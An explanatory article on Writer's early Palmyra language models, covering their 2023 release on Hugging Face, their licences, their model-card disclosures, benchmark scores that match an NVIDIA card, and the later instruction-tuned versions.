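# Writer's first Palmyra language models and their release on Hugging Face

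## The February 2023 launch and the company's reasons for releasing weights

Palmyra is a family of large language models, programs that generate text, from Writer, a San Francisco company that sells AI software to businesses. Writer launched the first three models on 13 February 2023. It released the two smaller ones as free downloads on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and kept the largest for paying customers. By about early 2024, *Models*, a table in Writer's developer documentation, listed seven free downloads and a longer list of models that only customers could use. In 2023 Writer's pitch relied on having built its models itself, but its flagship of August 2026, Palmyra X6, is a further-trained version of GLM 5.2, an open model from the developer Z.ai, according to SiliconANGLE's *Writer launches major agentic AI improvements with Palmyra X6 flagship model* (2026).

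### Writer before Palmyra

May Habib, a former investment professional who grew up in Lebanon, and Waseem AlShikh, a programmer from Syria, founded Writer in 2020, with Habib as chief executive and AlShikh as chief technology officer. They had already run a translation company together, Qordoba, whose clients included LinkedIn and HSBC, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm. The company history in Writer's *The world's enterprise AI pioneer* dates Qordoba's founding to 2013, while VentureBeat gives 2015, the year the founders incorporated it in the United States.

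The idea for Writer grew out of translation. In June 2017 researchers published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. Habib and AlShikh thought that, besides translating French into English, it might also rewrite text to follow a company's house style, as Habib recalled in *May Habib is challenging a $13 billion incumbent with WRITER* (2023), a profile by Insight Partners, one of Writer's investors. The early product did roughly that. It turned marketing departments' static style guides into an assistant that corrected employees' copy as they typed, according to *Virtual Marketing Copy Assistant Startup Writer Raises $21M* (2021).

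Customers paid by subscription for help with editing. Software that would write for them was harder to sell, and Habib told Insight Partners that she removed a slide promising "AI writing" from her presentations because it frightened people. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed buyers' attitudes. Writer launched Palmyra less than three months later.

AlShikh told Patel, in the article *Startup Pens Generative AI Success Story With NVIDIA NeMo* on the chipmaker NVIDIA's blog, that before the launch his first engineers had spent almost six months on a network of about 128 million parameters that "barely worked". Palmyra Small has the same number of parameters, but AlShikh did not say whether it was the same model.

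### What a company publishes when it publishes a model

A parameter is a number that training adjusts, and "5B" means five billion of them. The count indicates a model's ability roughly and its hardware needs much more reliably. At the common 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so a 5B model takes up about 10 gigabytes and fits on a single good graphics card. A 20B model takes up about 40 gigabytes and needs data-centre equipment.

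Palmyra Small and Palmyra Base were base models, meaning they had been trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Users mainly get useful work from a base model by putting a few worked examples in the prompt or by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on their own material. Instruction tuning, a kind of fine-tuning that uses pairs of requests and good responses, produces a model that does what a user asks without examples.

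Open weights are a model's trained parameters, published for others to download and run. The developer may or may not also publish the training data and code. Many people call such releases "open source", as Writer did, although in ordinary software that phrase means that everything needed to rebuild the program is available.

A downloadable model normally comes with a model card, a page where the developer describes the model's origin, data, licence, test results and limits. Writer's model card *Palmyra Base* (2023) is typical in form, with scores on a set of language-understanding tests, a warning that offensive content may appear unexpectedly, and advice to check the output before releasing it.

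Apache 2.0, a widely used software licence, and the Creative Commons Attribution licence, CC BY 4.0, both let anyone use, modify and redistribute a model, including in paid products, without asking permission. Apache 2.0 requires anyone who redistributes the work to pass on the licence and notices and mark the files they have changed. It also grants users a licence to any of the contributors' patents that the work would otherwise infringe. CC BY 4.0 requires users to credit the source and indicate changes. Its drafters intended it more for texts, images and data than for software, and it grants no patent rights. Both licences are irrevocable for users who keep to the terms, so a developer who later takes a model offline cannot cancel the rights of people who already have a copy.

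Writer listed Small and Base under Apache 2.0 in its developer documentation. The company mentioned free downloads in its press release and blog post of early 2023 but did not name a licence in either.

### The announcement

| Model | Parameters | Size at 16-bit precision | Access at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmyra Small | 128 million | about 0.26 GB | Free download |
| Palmyra Base | 5 billion | about 10 GB | Free download |
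| Palmyra Large | 20 billion | about 40 GB | Writer's platform and API, for enterprise customers |

The model files were public before the launch was announced. AlShikh uploaded the weights of Base on 3 February, and Writer finished a round of edits to the model card on 8 February, according to the commit history of *palmyra-base* (2023), Writer's Hugging Face repository for the model.

Palmyra Large already generated the text that enterprise customers saw in Writer's product. Writer now also offered an API, which let a customer's own software send text to Large and receive its output. According to the press release as it appeared in insideHPC's *Generative AI Platform Writer Launches 3 Enterprise Models* (2023), Writer charged one cent per 1,000 tokens, which it described as half the price of OpenAI's DaVinci-003, and included unlimited fine-tuning for enterprise customers. Writer later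 published Large's weights with a model card, *Palmyra Large* (2023), whose suggested citation is dated March 2023.

Writer recommended Large for work from an instruction alone or from a handful of examples. It recommended Small and Base for specific tasks where the user had "a good set of example data", which small base models generally need.

Much of the coverage reprinted Writer's press release. insideHPC ran one version, and MarTech Series ran another, titled *Writer Launches Three New Generative AI Models for the Enterprise*, with a different endorsement from Hugging Face, which hosted the downloads. In one version, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called Writer's models the "most up-to-date, secure models" for bringing machine learning into business. In the other, its product director, Jeff Boudier, welcomed them to the site. Neither man cited test results. TechCrunch,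 a technology news site, published its own story the same day under the headline "Writer deploys home-cooked large language models to power up enterprise copy".

### "Proprietary" and open at once

Writer called all three models "proprietary", including the two it was giving away. The word usually describes something its owner does not let others copy, and in that sense the announcement contradicts itself. Two weeks after the launch, in a post on Writer's blog titled *Palmyra LLMs empower secure, enterprise-grade generative AI for business*, Weaver (2023) introduced a "trio of proprietary large language models" and then described two of the three as open source.

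Writer did not define the term, but it most likely meant that the company had built and owned the models, whereas many other makers of writing tools rented a model from OpenAI. TechCrunch's description "home-cooked" supports this reading, as does Boudier's comment in MarTech Series, where he praised Writer for sharing "proprietary models with the community in fully open source releases". Owning the models is compatible with an open licence, because a company that publishes under Apache 2.0 keeps its copyright and gives everyone else permission to use the work.

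"Open source" is the looser of Writer's two labels, and Habib later objected to other companies' use of it. In Runtime's *Writer's May Habib*, she explained why Writer trained its own models, saying, "Open source is not really open source, it's open weight." She argued that a bank or an insurer will ask what went into a model, and that a supplier building on someone else's weights cannot answer. A bank that downloaded Palmyra Base in 2023 would have had the same question for Writer, because the model card described the training data as the company's "custom data".

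### The reasons Writer gave

Writer explained the free downloads most directly in a short paragraph of Weaver's post. She wrote that the company had opened Small and Base because it wanted to "empower the next generation of AI innovation". She contrasted Writer with OpenAI and Cohere, another seller of language models to businesses, because anyone could download Palmyra and develop or fine-tune on top of it. Elsewhere in the post she said the release let everyone "build their own LLM environment". Habib similarly argued in the press release that every organisation needed a strategy for generative AI, and said Writer was widening access through the free small models and the API to the large one.

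In the press release, Writer also argued that Small and Base were a much better option than using OpenAI because they were inexpensive to run and host. The comparison holds for a narrow task that a small model can learn from examples, but it has little bearing on open-ended requests, for which Writer itself recommended Large.

Privacy took up far more of the launch material than either of these, mostly in connection with the paid service. Habib said that no enterprise leader wanted company data to become "fodder for someone else's foundation model, including ours". Writer promised not to put customers' fine-tuning text into its own models or anyone else's, and it advertised security certifications to support the promise. API customers still send their text to Writer and rely on its word, while someone who downloads Base and runs it on a private server sends Writer nothing. The downloads therefore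 offered stronger protection of the kind Habib described. Weaver made the connection only briefly, remarking that Writer did not collect data from people using its models.

Writer (2023) made its full argument for self-hosting three months later, in a press release of 11 May that offered enterprise customers a "self-hosted LLM", a Palmyra model they could run on their own premises or in their own cloud account. The listed benefits were that data stayed on the customer's network, the customer decided how to configure the model and when to update it, and API outages and rate limits no longer mattered. Anyone with the engineers to run Small and Base could get most of these benefits for free, and Writer was charging for larger models and for support.

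### Motives that outsiders saw

Investors and analysts explained Writer's strategy in commercial terms. Contrary Research described self-hosting and Writer's tools for connecting company data to its models as "key differentiators" for customers with strict security requirements. It argued that such products made Writer a supplier of complete systems, while rivals sold only a model or an API. In *How Writer CEO May Habib Is Making GenAI Work For the Enterprise*, from the venture capital firm Madrona, Habib said that the models were built from scratch and were "not fine-tuned open source", a description that no longer fits the company's flagship. Madrona's Vivek Ramaswami then told her that building its own models had been a big part of Writer's "moat", or protection against competitors.

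These comments explain why Writer would want to own models and let clients host them, but not why it gave two away. The way Writer divided the range suggests that it may have expected developers who outgrew Base to move to Large through the API. Weaver came close to saying so in the subheading above her paragraph on the free models, which described them as being for "enterprise companies in-the-making". Contrary Research interpreted Writer's later free plan for developers as this kind of entry point, but applying the same motive to the February 2023 downloads is an inference.

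### The claim about business writing

Writer said Palmyra's training text distinguished it from other models, but worded the claim in several ways. The press release described the three models as the only ones in production whose training data had been "specifically curated for enterprise AI use cases", and later called Palmyra "the only LLM trained primarily on business writing and marketing data". Weaver wrote that the models had business writing and marketing data "as their focus". "Primarily" implies that such writing made up most of the text, while "focus" could describe a smaller share. Writer gave neither percentages nor the total amount of data in either place.

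Weaver also argued that the data should matter because general models learn from broad collections of text that have little to do with a particular business. As a result, she said, they make factual errors and miss the company's vocabulary and tone, and employees lose the time they saved because they have to correct the drafts. Habib told VentureBeat about a year after the launch that she had always held the contrarian view that enterprises need smaller models with carefully chosen, up-to-date training data.

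VentureBeat asked Habib about an objection from Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. Citing a paper about BloombergGPT, a model for finance, Mollick had written that the best general models beat specialised ones even in the specialised models' own fields, and that a company's special data may be worth less than it thinks. Habib replied that medical models had beaten GPT-4 on a Stanford leaderboard, and that once a model is good enough, a specialised one is easier to manage and cheaper to run. Her first point supports the use of specialised data, but her second is mainly an argument for small models and would hold even if the business writing had made no difference to Palmyra's quality.

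## How the first models were built and what their model cards disclosed

Palmyra Small and Palmyra Base are decoder-only transformers, the same broad design as OpenAI's GPT models. Such a model splits text into tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer can update a token's list with information from earlier tokens but not later ones. The model then assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

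Training uses the same prediction. For each position in the training text, the training software computes a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 1.39 for a probability of 0.25 and 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. The software then adjusts the parameters to lower the average penalty. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the correct answer at each position is the next token in the text.

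Writer's listing of the Base files has the tag "gpt2". The tag means that the files follow the layout of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, and that Hugging Face's Transformers library can load them with a few lines of code. It describes the network's structure but doesn't indicate where the parameters came from.

Base's weights fill two files, of 9.99 GB and 714 MB, or about 10.7 GB in total. The files use BFloat16, a number format that takes two bytes per parameter, so they hold about 5.35 billion parameters, which Writer rounded to the advertised 5B.

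Small, with 128 million parameters, is about a fortieth of that size. In its model card, *Palmyra Small 128M*, Writer recommended it for parsing text, simple classification, correcting addresses and recognising keywords. Writer recommended Base for sentiment classification and summarisation.

The sizes are close to standard ones in NeMo, NVIDIA's toolkit for training and running language models. NVIDIA's *Training with Predefined Configurations* provides ready-made settings for GPT models of 126M, 5B, 20B, 40B and 175B parameters. Writer may have started from those settings for Base, although AlShikh told Patel that the company built its first model, with about 128 million parameters, before being introduced to NeMo.

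### Two versions of the Base card

Writer rewrote the Palmyra Base model card at least twice. The first version, revision 86b46ed, was titled "Writer-5B" and put the model under the CC BY 4.0 license. It included instructions for installing NeMo and starting a server, a table of training data, and scores on nine tests. The current card, titled "Palmyra Base 5B", lists the Apache 2.0 license, gives instructions for the Transformers library instead, and has a different set of test results. It replaces the data table with one sentence stating that Writer trained the model on its "custom dataset".

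Writer withdrew the details of the data before it changed the licence. In an intermediate version, it had already replaced the data table with the "custom dataset" sentence and dropped the nine scores, but the licence was still CC BY 4.0.

The new licence added a patent grant but otherwise made little practical difference to most users. Writer gave no reason on the card for the switch. It later placed Base and Small in a Hugging Face collection labelled "Palmyra (apache 2.0 license)".

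### The training data

The Writer-5B card gave more information about data than the other card. Its table listed Writer's sources alongside those of MassiveText, the collection that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind used to train its 280-billion-parameter model Gopher.

| Source | Tokens available to Writer | Writer's sampling share | MassiveText share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (filtered mC4; MassiveWeb for DeepMind) | 1,331 billion | 58% | 48% |
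| Books | 24 billion | 27% | 27% |
| News (RealNews for Writer) | 21 billion | 10% | 10% |
| Wikipedia | 2 billion | 5% | 2% |
| C4, a second web collection | None listed | None listed | 10% |
| Code from GitHub | None listed | None listed | 3% |

mC4 is a multilingual collection of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The sampling share is the fraction of training text drawn from a source, which can differ greatly from the source's size. In every 100 billion tokens of training, this mix would include 27 billion from books, slightly more than the whole book collection. It would go through Wikipedia two and a half times and use only about 4% of the available web text. Writer did not state how many tokens it used in total.

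In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) chose the MassiveText shares to maximise Gopher's performance on later tests. Writer most likely took this general-purpose data mix from DeepMind and reassigned the shares of the two sources it left out, C4 and GitHub. Writer's 58% for web text equals the 48% of DeepMind's main web collection plus C4's 10%, and its 5% for Wikipedia equals DeepMind's 2% plus GitHub's 3%. The shares for books and news are unchanged.

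The mix gives little support to Writer's launch claim that business writing and marketing made up most of Palmyra's training text. None of the four sources specialises in either. Web pages do include company sites, product descriptions and press releases, and Writer did not describe its filter, which may have favoured them. If the books, news and Wikipedia articles contained no business writing, it would have had to make up about 86% of the filtered web text to reach half of the total. Counting every news article as business writing would lower that figure to about 69%. insideHPC printed a milder claim, that the data was curated for enterprise use, which could describe almost any filtered collection.

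However, the table may not accurately record the training. It had empty rows for "TrustedWeb" and "youtube", as a planning document might. The card's reference list also cited The Pile, an 800 GB text collection from the research group EleutherAI, which does not appear in the mix. The table also covered only the 5B model, while Writer made its claim about all three.

### Nine scores that match NVIDIA's

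NVIDIA's model card for *NeMo Megatron-GPT 5B* does list The Pile as the training data. NVIDIA released that model under CC BY 4.0. All nine test scores on the Writer-5B card are identical to those on NVIDIA's card.

| Test | Writer-5B card | NVIDIA's 5B card | NVIDIA's 1.3B card |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.3976 | 0.3976 | 0.3012 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.5566 | 0.5566 | 0.4596 |
| RACE-middle | 0.5007 | 0.5007 | 0.4590 |
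| RACE-high | 0.4171 | 0.4171 | 0.3797 |
| Winogrande | 0.6133 | 0.6133 | 0.5343 |
| RTE | 0.5812 | 0.5812 | 0.5451 |
| BoolQ | 0.6356 | 0.6356 | 0.5979 |
| HellaSwag | 0.6298 | 0.6298 | 0.4443 |
| PiQA | 0.7492 | 0.7492 | 0.6834 |

Two separately trained models are very unlikely to get the same scores on nine tests, to four decimal places, by chance. NVIDIA's card for a smaller model in the same series, *nemo megatron gpt 1.3B*, has the same layout but different scores. The matching scores are therefore not placeholder text, and they most likely come from NVIDIA's tests of its own 5B model.

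One explanation is that Writer used NVIDIA's card as a template and published it before replacing the scores. The installation steps, limitations paragraph, licence text and four references are nearly identical on the two cards. Some of Writer's edits were also incomplete. NVIDIA's example splits each layer of the model across two GPUs. Writer changed the split and the command to use four, but the sentence above the command still ended "on two GPUs". The reference to The Pile could also be left over from NVIDIA's card. Whoever missed those details could have missed the scores too, which were gone from the next known version.

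The other explanation is that Writer derived Base's weights from NVIDIA's. The two models have the same nominal size, and Writer worked with NVIDIA's software. CC BY 4.0 would have allowed Writer to convert NVIDIA's model to another format, train it further and sell services based on it, as long as it credited NVIDIA. In the Writer-5B card, Writer credited the NeMo toolkit but did not mention starting from an NVIDIA model.

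The matching scores support this explanation only if Writer published NVIDIA's weights unchanged, in which case the nine figures would have been correct for Base as well. Any substantial further training would have changed at least some of the scores, and Writer would still have had to copy the old figures from NVIDIA's card. The data table, insofar as it is reliable, is evidence against unchanged weights because it describes a different collection from The Pile.

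The Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking, later provided some independent evidence by running one fixed set of tests on downloadable models. Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results*, a proposal to add the scores to the Base card, lists 31.91 on ARC, 55.39 on HellaSwag and 58.09 on Winogrande for Base. The corresponding figures on the Writer-5B card were 39.76, 62.98 and 61.33 percent.

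NVIDIA's scores were zero-shot, meaning that the model was given no worked examples before each question, while the leaderboard supplied 25 examples for ARC, ten for HellaSwag and five for Winogrande. Examples usually help a base model, so Base would be expected to score higher on the leaderboard. EleutherAI's *GPT-J 6B*, the card for an open model of similar size, gives a zero-shot HellaSwag score of 66.1, and Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results* for GPT-J gives a leaderboard score of 67.54. GPT-J therefore scored 1.4 points higher on the leaderboard, whereas Base scored 7.6 points lower there than on its first card.

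Different testing software can also change a score substantially. In NVIDIA's *GPT Results*, a 5B model scores 46.45% on HellaSwag by one method and 60.85% by another, which adjusts for answer length. NVIDIA does not state whether this is the 5B model on its card. In *Palmyra x6 Technical Report*, Writer researchers Du, Kamble and colleagues (2026) wrote that scores from different test set-ups are "*not* directly comparable".

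The leaderboard results therefore make it less likely that Base is an unchanged copy of NVIDIA's model, but do not rule it out. They are much weaker evidence against Base being a version that Writer had trained further, because training on different text can lower scores on general tests. File sizes do not help either, because packaging affects them too much. The three checkpoints in NVIDIA's *nemo-megatron-gpt-5B* repository take up 8.02, 18.8 and 20.2 GB, while Base takes up 10.7 GB.

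Neither company appears to have explained the match publicly. In Patel's article, AlShikh described NeMo as a tool for training Writer's own models. He said it had cut the time to build a new billion-parameter model from four and a half months to 16 days. He mentioned models with three, 20 and 40 billion parameters, but not a 5B model or any weights from NVIDIA. His account makes it plausible that Writer trained Base itself, but does not cover Base directly.

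A copied template is the simpler explanation, because it accounts for both the scores and the other leftovers on the card. A researcher with both sets of weights could test this by comparing them. A lightly retrained copy's weights stay close to the original's, unlike those of a model trained from a separate random starting point, which are unrelated.

### The SuperGLUE results

Writer replaced the nine scores with results on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks introduced in 2019. The results are easier to interpret when compared with the score that guessing would produce.

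| Task | What the model must do | Base's score | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a paragraph | 64.43% | 50% |
| CB | Decide whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither | 10.71% | 33% |
| COPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect from two | 76.00% | 50% |
| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 50.00% | 50% |
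| WSC | Decide what a pronoun refers to | 36.54% | 50% |
| MultiRC | Mark every correct answer in a list | 1.26% | Depends on the list and the scoring |
| ReCoRD | Fill a gap in a statement about a news story | 83.29% exact matches | Depends on the number of candidates |

The COPA result is clearly better than guessing, and the ReCoRD result is also strong. Both tasks suit a base model, which can compare how probable the text is with each candidate answer. The BoolQ result is weaker than it looks, because about 62% of the answers are "yes" and a program that always answered "yes" would score only about two points less than Base.

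On WiC, Base did no better than chance. Much larger models also failed this task at the time. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, reports that the 175-billion-parameter model scored 49.4% even with worked examples. Base's failure on WiC is therefore little evidence of a weakness particular to Base.

On CB, by contrast, GPT-3 reached 75.6% with examples, while Base scored 10.71%. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) describes CB as a choice among three options, so Base scored far below the 33% expected from guessing. The usual explanation is that the model chose one label almost every time, and that label was rarely correct. Developers normally report CB results on a set of only 56 questions, so Base's score corresponds to six right answers. Its 36.54% on WSC is also well below chance and may have a similar explanation.

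The MultiRC figure is hard to interpret because Writer did not say which metric it used. A MultiRC question can have several correct answers, and some scoring methods give credit only if the model judges every answer correctly. Under that rule, random guessing on a question with five possible answers would succeed about 3% of the time.

Writer's table also omits RTE, the eighth SuperGLUE task, and does not give the number of worked examples in each prompt. The card refers readers to GPT-3's "prompts and general experimental setup", but GPT-3's developers tested it with zero, one and several examples. None of the tasks measures sentiment classification or summarisation, the two uses at which Writer said Base "excels". The Small card has no test results.

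### Warnings about errors and offensive text

On both current cards, Writer warns users: "Never rely on Palmyra Base to produce factually correct results." It explains that the most probable next token does not always make the text accurate. On both cards, it also warns about offensive content and advises users to check output before release.

Writer adapted most of this language from EleutherAI's GPT-J card, where the equivalent advice was "Never depend upon GPT-J to produce factually accurate output." The description of Base's design and data closely follows the card for OPT, Meta AI's family of open models, including the remark about a trace of non-English text from Common Crawl. That remark is the only specific information about training data left on the current card. The suggested citation also seems to come from GPT-J's card. EleutherAI called its model "A 6 Billion Parameter Autoregressive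 Language Model", and Writer's version reads "Palmyra-base Parameter Autoregressive Language Model", with the number missing. The Small card has the same citation, including Base's name.

Readers cannot tell from the warnings what Writer had observed in Palmyra's own output, although developers often reuse standard wording on model cards and these warnings apply to any base model. Writer also left out useful details that EleutherAI had included. EleutherAI had named its training data and said that it contained profanity and abusive language. It had also advised against deploying GPT-J without fine-tuning, supervision or moderation, and explained that the model would not respond as ChatGPT does. In the intermediate version of the Base card, Writer recommended the model as a "general service chatbot", but it later removed that claim.

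The limitations paragraph in the earlier Writer-5B card, which matches NVIDIA's, stated that the training data contained toxic language and societal biases and that the model might amplify them, especially in response to toxic prompts. The current card has a "Limitations and Biases" heading, but the text below it does not mention social bias.

Neither the Small card nor any of these versions of the Base card reports a safety test. Such tests already existed, and Rae and colleagues had measured toxic output and bias in the Gopher models in 2021. In August 2026, Writer published far more about its flagship, Palmyra X6. Du and colleagues named the model they had built it on, described how they produced the data for its further training, and tested Palmyra X6 with 500 adversarial prompts on subjects such as weapons, terrorism and crime. It scored 67.0 out of 100 for safety with Writer's standard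 system message (instructions added to each request) and 55.4 without it.

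## The 20B model and the instruction-tuned versions

After Small and Base, Writer put six more Palmyra models on Hugging Face in 2023. One was Palmyra Large, which Writer had offered only to enterprise customers at launch, as insideHPC reported. Four others were tuned to follow instructions, hold a conversation or answer medical questions.

| Model | Date | Parent model | Data Writer named | Licence |
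|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palmyra 3B | By 2 March 2023 | None | "Custom dataset" | Apache 2.0 |
| Camel-5b | 10 April 2023 | Palmyra Base | About 70,000 requests and responses | Apache 2.0 |
| Palmyra Large | Uploaded around early 2023, public by 28 August | None | More than 800 billion tokens of "Palmyra-Index-Data" | CC BY 4.0, later Apache 2.0 |
| InstructPalmyra-20b | Begun around spring 2023, current weights from about August | Palmyra Large | About 70,000 requests and responses | Apache 2.0 |
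| Palmyra-Med-20b | Around July 2023, when Writer announced the paper | Palmyra Large | PubMedQA and MedQA | Apache 2.0 |
| Palmyra-20b-chat | 23 August 2023 | Palmyra Large, judging by its name and size | WizardLM and OpenOrca | Apache 2.0 |

Some dates are approximate because Hugging Face's file lists show only the rough age of old uploads. The citations on Writer's model cards are little help in dating the models. The medical model's card gives March 2023, but Writer had copied that citation, including the title, from Large's card.

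### Palmyra 3B

Writer had a repository for Palmyra 3B by 2 March 2023, according to the commit history of *palmyra-3B* (2023). In the model card, *Palmyra 3B*, Writer recommended the model for the same simple jobs as Small and called it the fastest of its models. The claim about speed is hard to believe, because Palmyra 3B is more than 20 times the size of Small.

The model also seems to be larger than its name suggests. A converted copy of its settings on Hugging Face lists 24 layers and a width of 4,096, so it represents each token with 4,096 numbers. In this design a layer of width *d* has about 12*d*² parameters, so 24 layers have about 4.8 billion. The vocabulary adds at least another 0.2 billion. The weights in Writer's *palmyra-3B* take up about 10.7 GB, the same as Palmyra Base's, which also points to roughly five billion parameters.

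Writer may have uploaded a 5B model under the wrong name. But AlShikh mentioned a three-billion-parameter model to Patel, so a real 3B model may have existed elsewhere. Either way, choosing this download over Base would not have saved a developer any memory.

### How Palmyra Large became a free download

Writer does not appear to have announced the public release of Large's weights or explained why it changed its mind. In its blog post on the Palmyra models, published about two weeks after the launch, Writer still described only Small and Base as open.

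The weights probably reached Hugging Face soon afterwards, as the upload ages in Writer's file list point to early 2023. The accompanying model card, Writer's *Palmyra Large 20B*, has a suggested citation dated March 2023 and lists a CC BY 4.0 licence.

However, Large's Hugging Face repository may have been private at first. The sample code on its first model card passes an access token, a kind of password that users need only for private or restricted models. The code on the 3B card doesn't use one.

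Outsiders could reach the repository by 28 August 2023, when a contributor called nbroad proposed an addition to the card, *add text-generation-inference example* (2023). Writer accepted it within hours. The record of the change by wassemgtk and nbroad identifies nbroad as Nicholas Broad, a Hugging Face employee. He might have had access before the public did, but Writer had released the chat version five days earlier, so there was little left to keep private.

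Writer also had less reason to protect Large by then, because it had a 40-billion-parameter model by July and was selling other models through its platform. That may explain the release, although Writer never gave it as the reason.

### Large's training data

On the first model card, Writer described the training data only as a "custom dataset" with a trace of non-English text from Common Crawl. On the current card, Writer adds that it trained Palmyra Large on more than 800 billion tokens of "Palmyra-Index-Data enhanced with curated corpora". The text was mostly English, and Writer claims the model has limited ability in German, Spanish, French and Swedish.

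Writer linked the name Palmyra-Index-Data to a Hugging Face dataset address in the card's source text, but it does not appear to have published a dataset there. Readers therefore know the dataset's name and token count, but not its sources or how much of the data came from each.

Palmyra-Index-Data was probably a different mix from the one used to train Base, unless the table on the first Base card was never accurate. Books made up 27% of the mix in that table, which would be 216 billion of Large's 800 billion tokens, but Writer listed only 24 billion tokens of books. With that mix, Large would have gone through every book nine times and through Wikipedia 20 times.

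Writer was more open about bias on this card than on the current Base card, warning that Large would carry "the stereotypes and biases commonly encountered online" because its training text represented the web. The warning, the advice on guardrails and the phrase "enhanced with curated corpora" appear to come from the card for Falcon-40B, an open model that the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released in May 2023. If so, Writer added them months after uploading the weights, and they describe web-trained models in general. Falcon's developers published a large part of their web dataset, which Writer did not do.

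### Instruction tuning with Camel and InstructPalmyra

Camel-5b was Writer's first downloadable model trained to follow instructions. Writer uploaded the weights on 10 April 2023, according to its *camel-5b-hf* (2023), and revised the model card more than 20 times over the following week. Baseten, which hosts models for others, provided the software for running it and announced it in its *New in April 2023* (2023).

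The name Camel was a joke about LLaMA, Meta AI's family of models. In the model card, *Camel 5B*, Writer praised the camel and called the llama "a glorified lawnmower with an attitude problem". An early version of the card had the tag "llama", which could have worried businesses because Meta then allowed only non-commercial use of LLaMA. Writer named Palmyra Base as Camel's parent model and later removed the tag. Palmyra Base's card still had a line giving its old CC BY 4.0 licence alongside the new Apache 2.0 one, and Writer deleted that line on 14 April, four days after Camel came out.

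Writer made Camel by instruction-tuning Base. The usual procedure starts with a template, a fixed text that introduces the instruction and marks where the response should begin. The developer inserts a request, adds the desired response and converts the whole text into tokens. The model predicts the tokens in order, and the training software computes the same −ln p penalty as in the original training. Many developers count the penalty only on the response, so the model learns to answer requests rather than write them. Writer did not say whether it did this for Camel.

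Writer's sample code includes a request to describe a futuristic device for space travel. Palmyra Base might continue with a second request, because lists of writing exercises are common on the web. Training the model on that request paired with a description makes a description more likely and another exercise less likely. After training on thousands of varied pairs of requests and responses, the model also answers requests that were not in the data, especially when the user puts them into the template used in training.

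Writer tuned InstructPalmyra-20b from Large in the same way. The model card, Writer's *InstructPalmyra-20b*, repeats Camel's description almost word for word, including the "approximately 70,000 instruction-response records" that Writer's linguists had "generated". Writer probably used the same records for both models, though it did not say so. The history in *InstructPalmyra-20b* suggests that Writer posted a first version around spring 2023 and replaced the weights around August. Writer also set up a public demo, *instruct-palmyra-20b*, which ran on Baseten's machines. *InstructPalmyra*, a notice on a Korean forum for PyTorch developers, reported the release and noted the Apache 2.0 licence.

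"Generated" could mean that the linguists wrote the records by hand or that they used a language model to help. At five minutes each, writing 70,000 records by hand would take about 5,800 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work for one person. A team could do that, but Writer did not publish the records or explain how it made them.

The origin of the records mattered to business users because Stanford researchers had used an OpenAI model to produce the best-known alternative, a set of 52,000 records. They tuned a LLaMA model on that set and released it as Alpaca in March 2023, for non-commercial use only. A company could not safely build a product on Alpaca, but Writer offered Camel under Apache 2.0 and said its own staff had produced the data.

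Writer used Alpaca's prompt template. The wording and headings on the Camel and InstructPalmyra cards match Stanford's, apart from a missing full stop, and Writer kept the variable name from Stanford's code. The template isn't evidence of who wrote the 70,000 records, since anyone can put their own data into it.

Writer also labelled both models "InstructGPT", the name of an OpenAI method. After training a model on requests and responses, OpenAI had people rank its responses, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and then adjusted the first model to score well with the second. Writer described only the first step for Camel and InstructPalmyra, so the label probably refers to their purpose, following instructions, rather than to how they were trained.

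### A mistake in the sample code

The InstructPalmyra card includes a short Python program for trying out the model. It loads the weights at 16-bit precision and stores the space-travel request under the name `instruction`. It also defines two versions of the template, one for a request on its own and one with an extra section for material to work on, such as an article to summarise.

The program chooses between the two versions of the prompt by checking whether `input` is empty. Writer never gave `input` a value, which would normally stop a program with an error. But Python has a built-in function of that name, which reads what a user types at the keyboard. Python treats a function as non-empty, so the program always picks the version with the extra section and inserts the function's name there as text. The model is asked to describe a space-travel device and receives `<built-in function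 input>` as its supporting material.

The rest of the program works as intended. It has the model continue the prompt up to a total of 256 tokens, including the prompt. It then prints only the response, so a user would not see the stray words. Setting `input` to an empty string before the check fixes the problem.

The Camel card has the same code, so anyone who copied either example tested the model with a slightly corrupted prompt. The effect on quality may be small because the instruction is still clear, but nobody seems to have measured it.

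### How far tuning changed the models' behaviour

In *Becoming self-instruct*, Writer researchers AlShikh, Daaboul and colleagues (2023) measured whether tuned models answer requests more often than base models. They gave models 7,340 prompts, about half of them cut off partway, as in "What is the difference between HTML". A helpful assistant should ask what the user meant, while a base model tends to finish the sentence. A separate classifier sorted the outputs into answers and continuations, with 97% accuracy in the researchers' checks. A model's instruction-following score is the share of its outputs that the classifier counted as answers.

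| Model | Complete prompts | Cut-off prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmyra Base | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Palmyra Large | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Palmyra-instruct | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Palmyra-X | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| OpenAI's text-davinci-003 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 (base model) | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Large has four times as many parameters as Base but did no better, so size alone did not make a Palmyra model answer requests. Palmyra-instruct answered 86% of complete requests, close to the rate of the OpenAI model whose price Writer had undercut at launch. The paper does not specify whether "Palmyra-instruct" was the downloadable 20B model or the 30B version that Writer sold.

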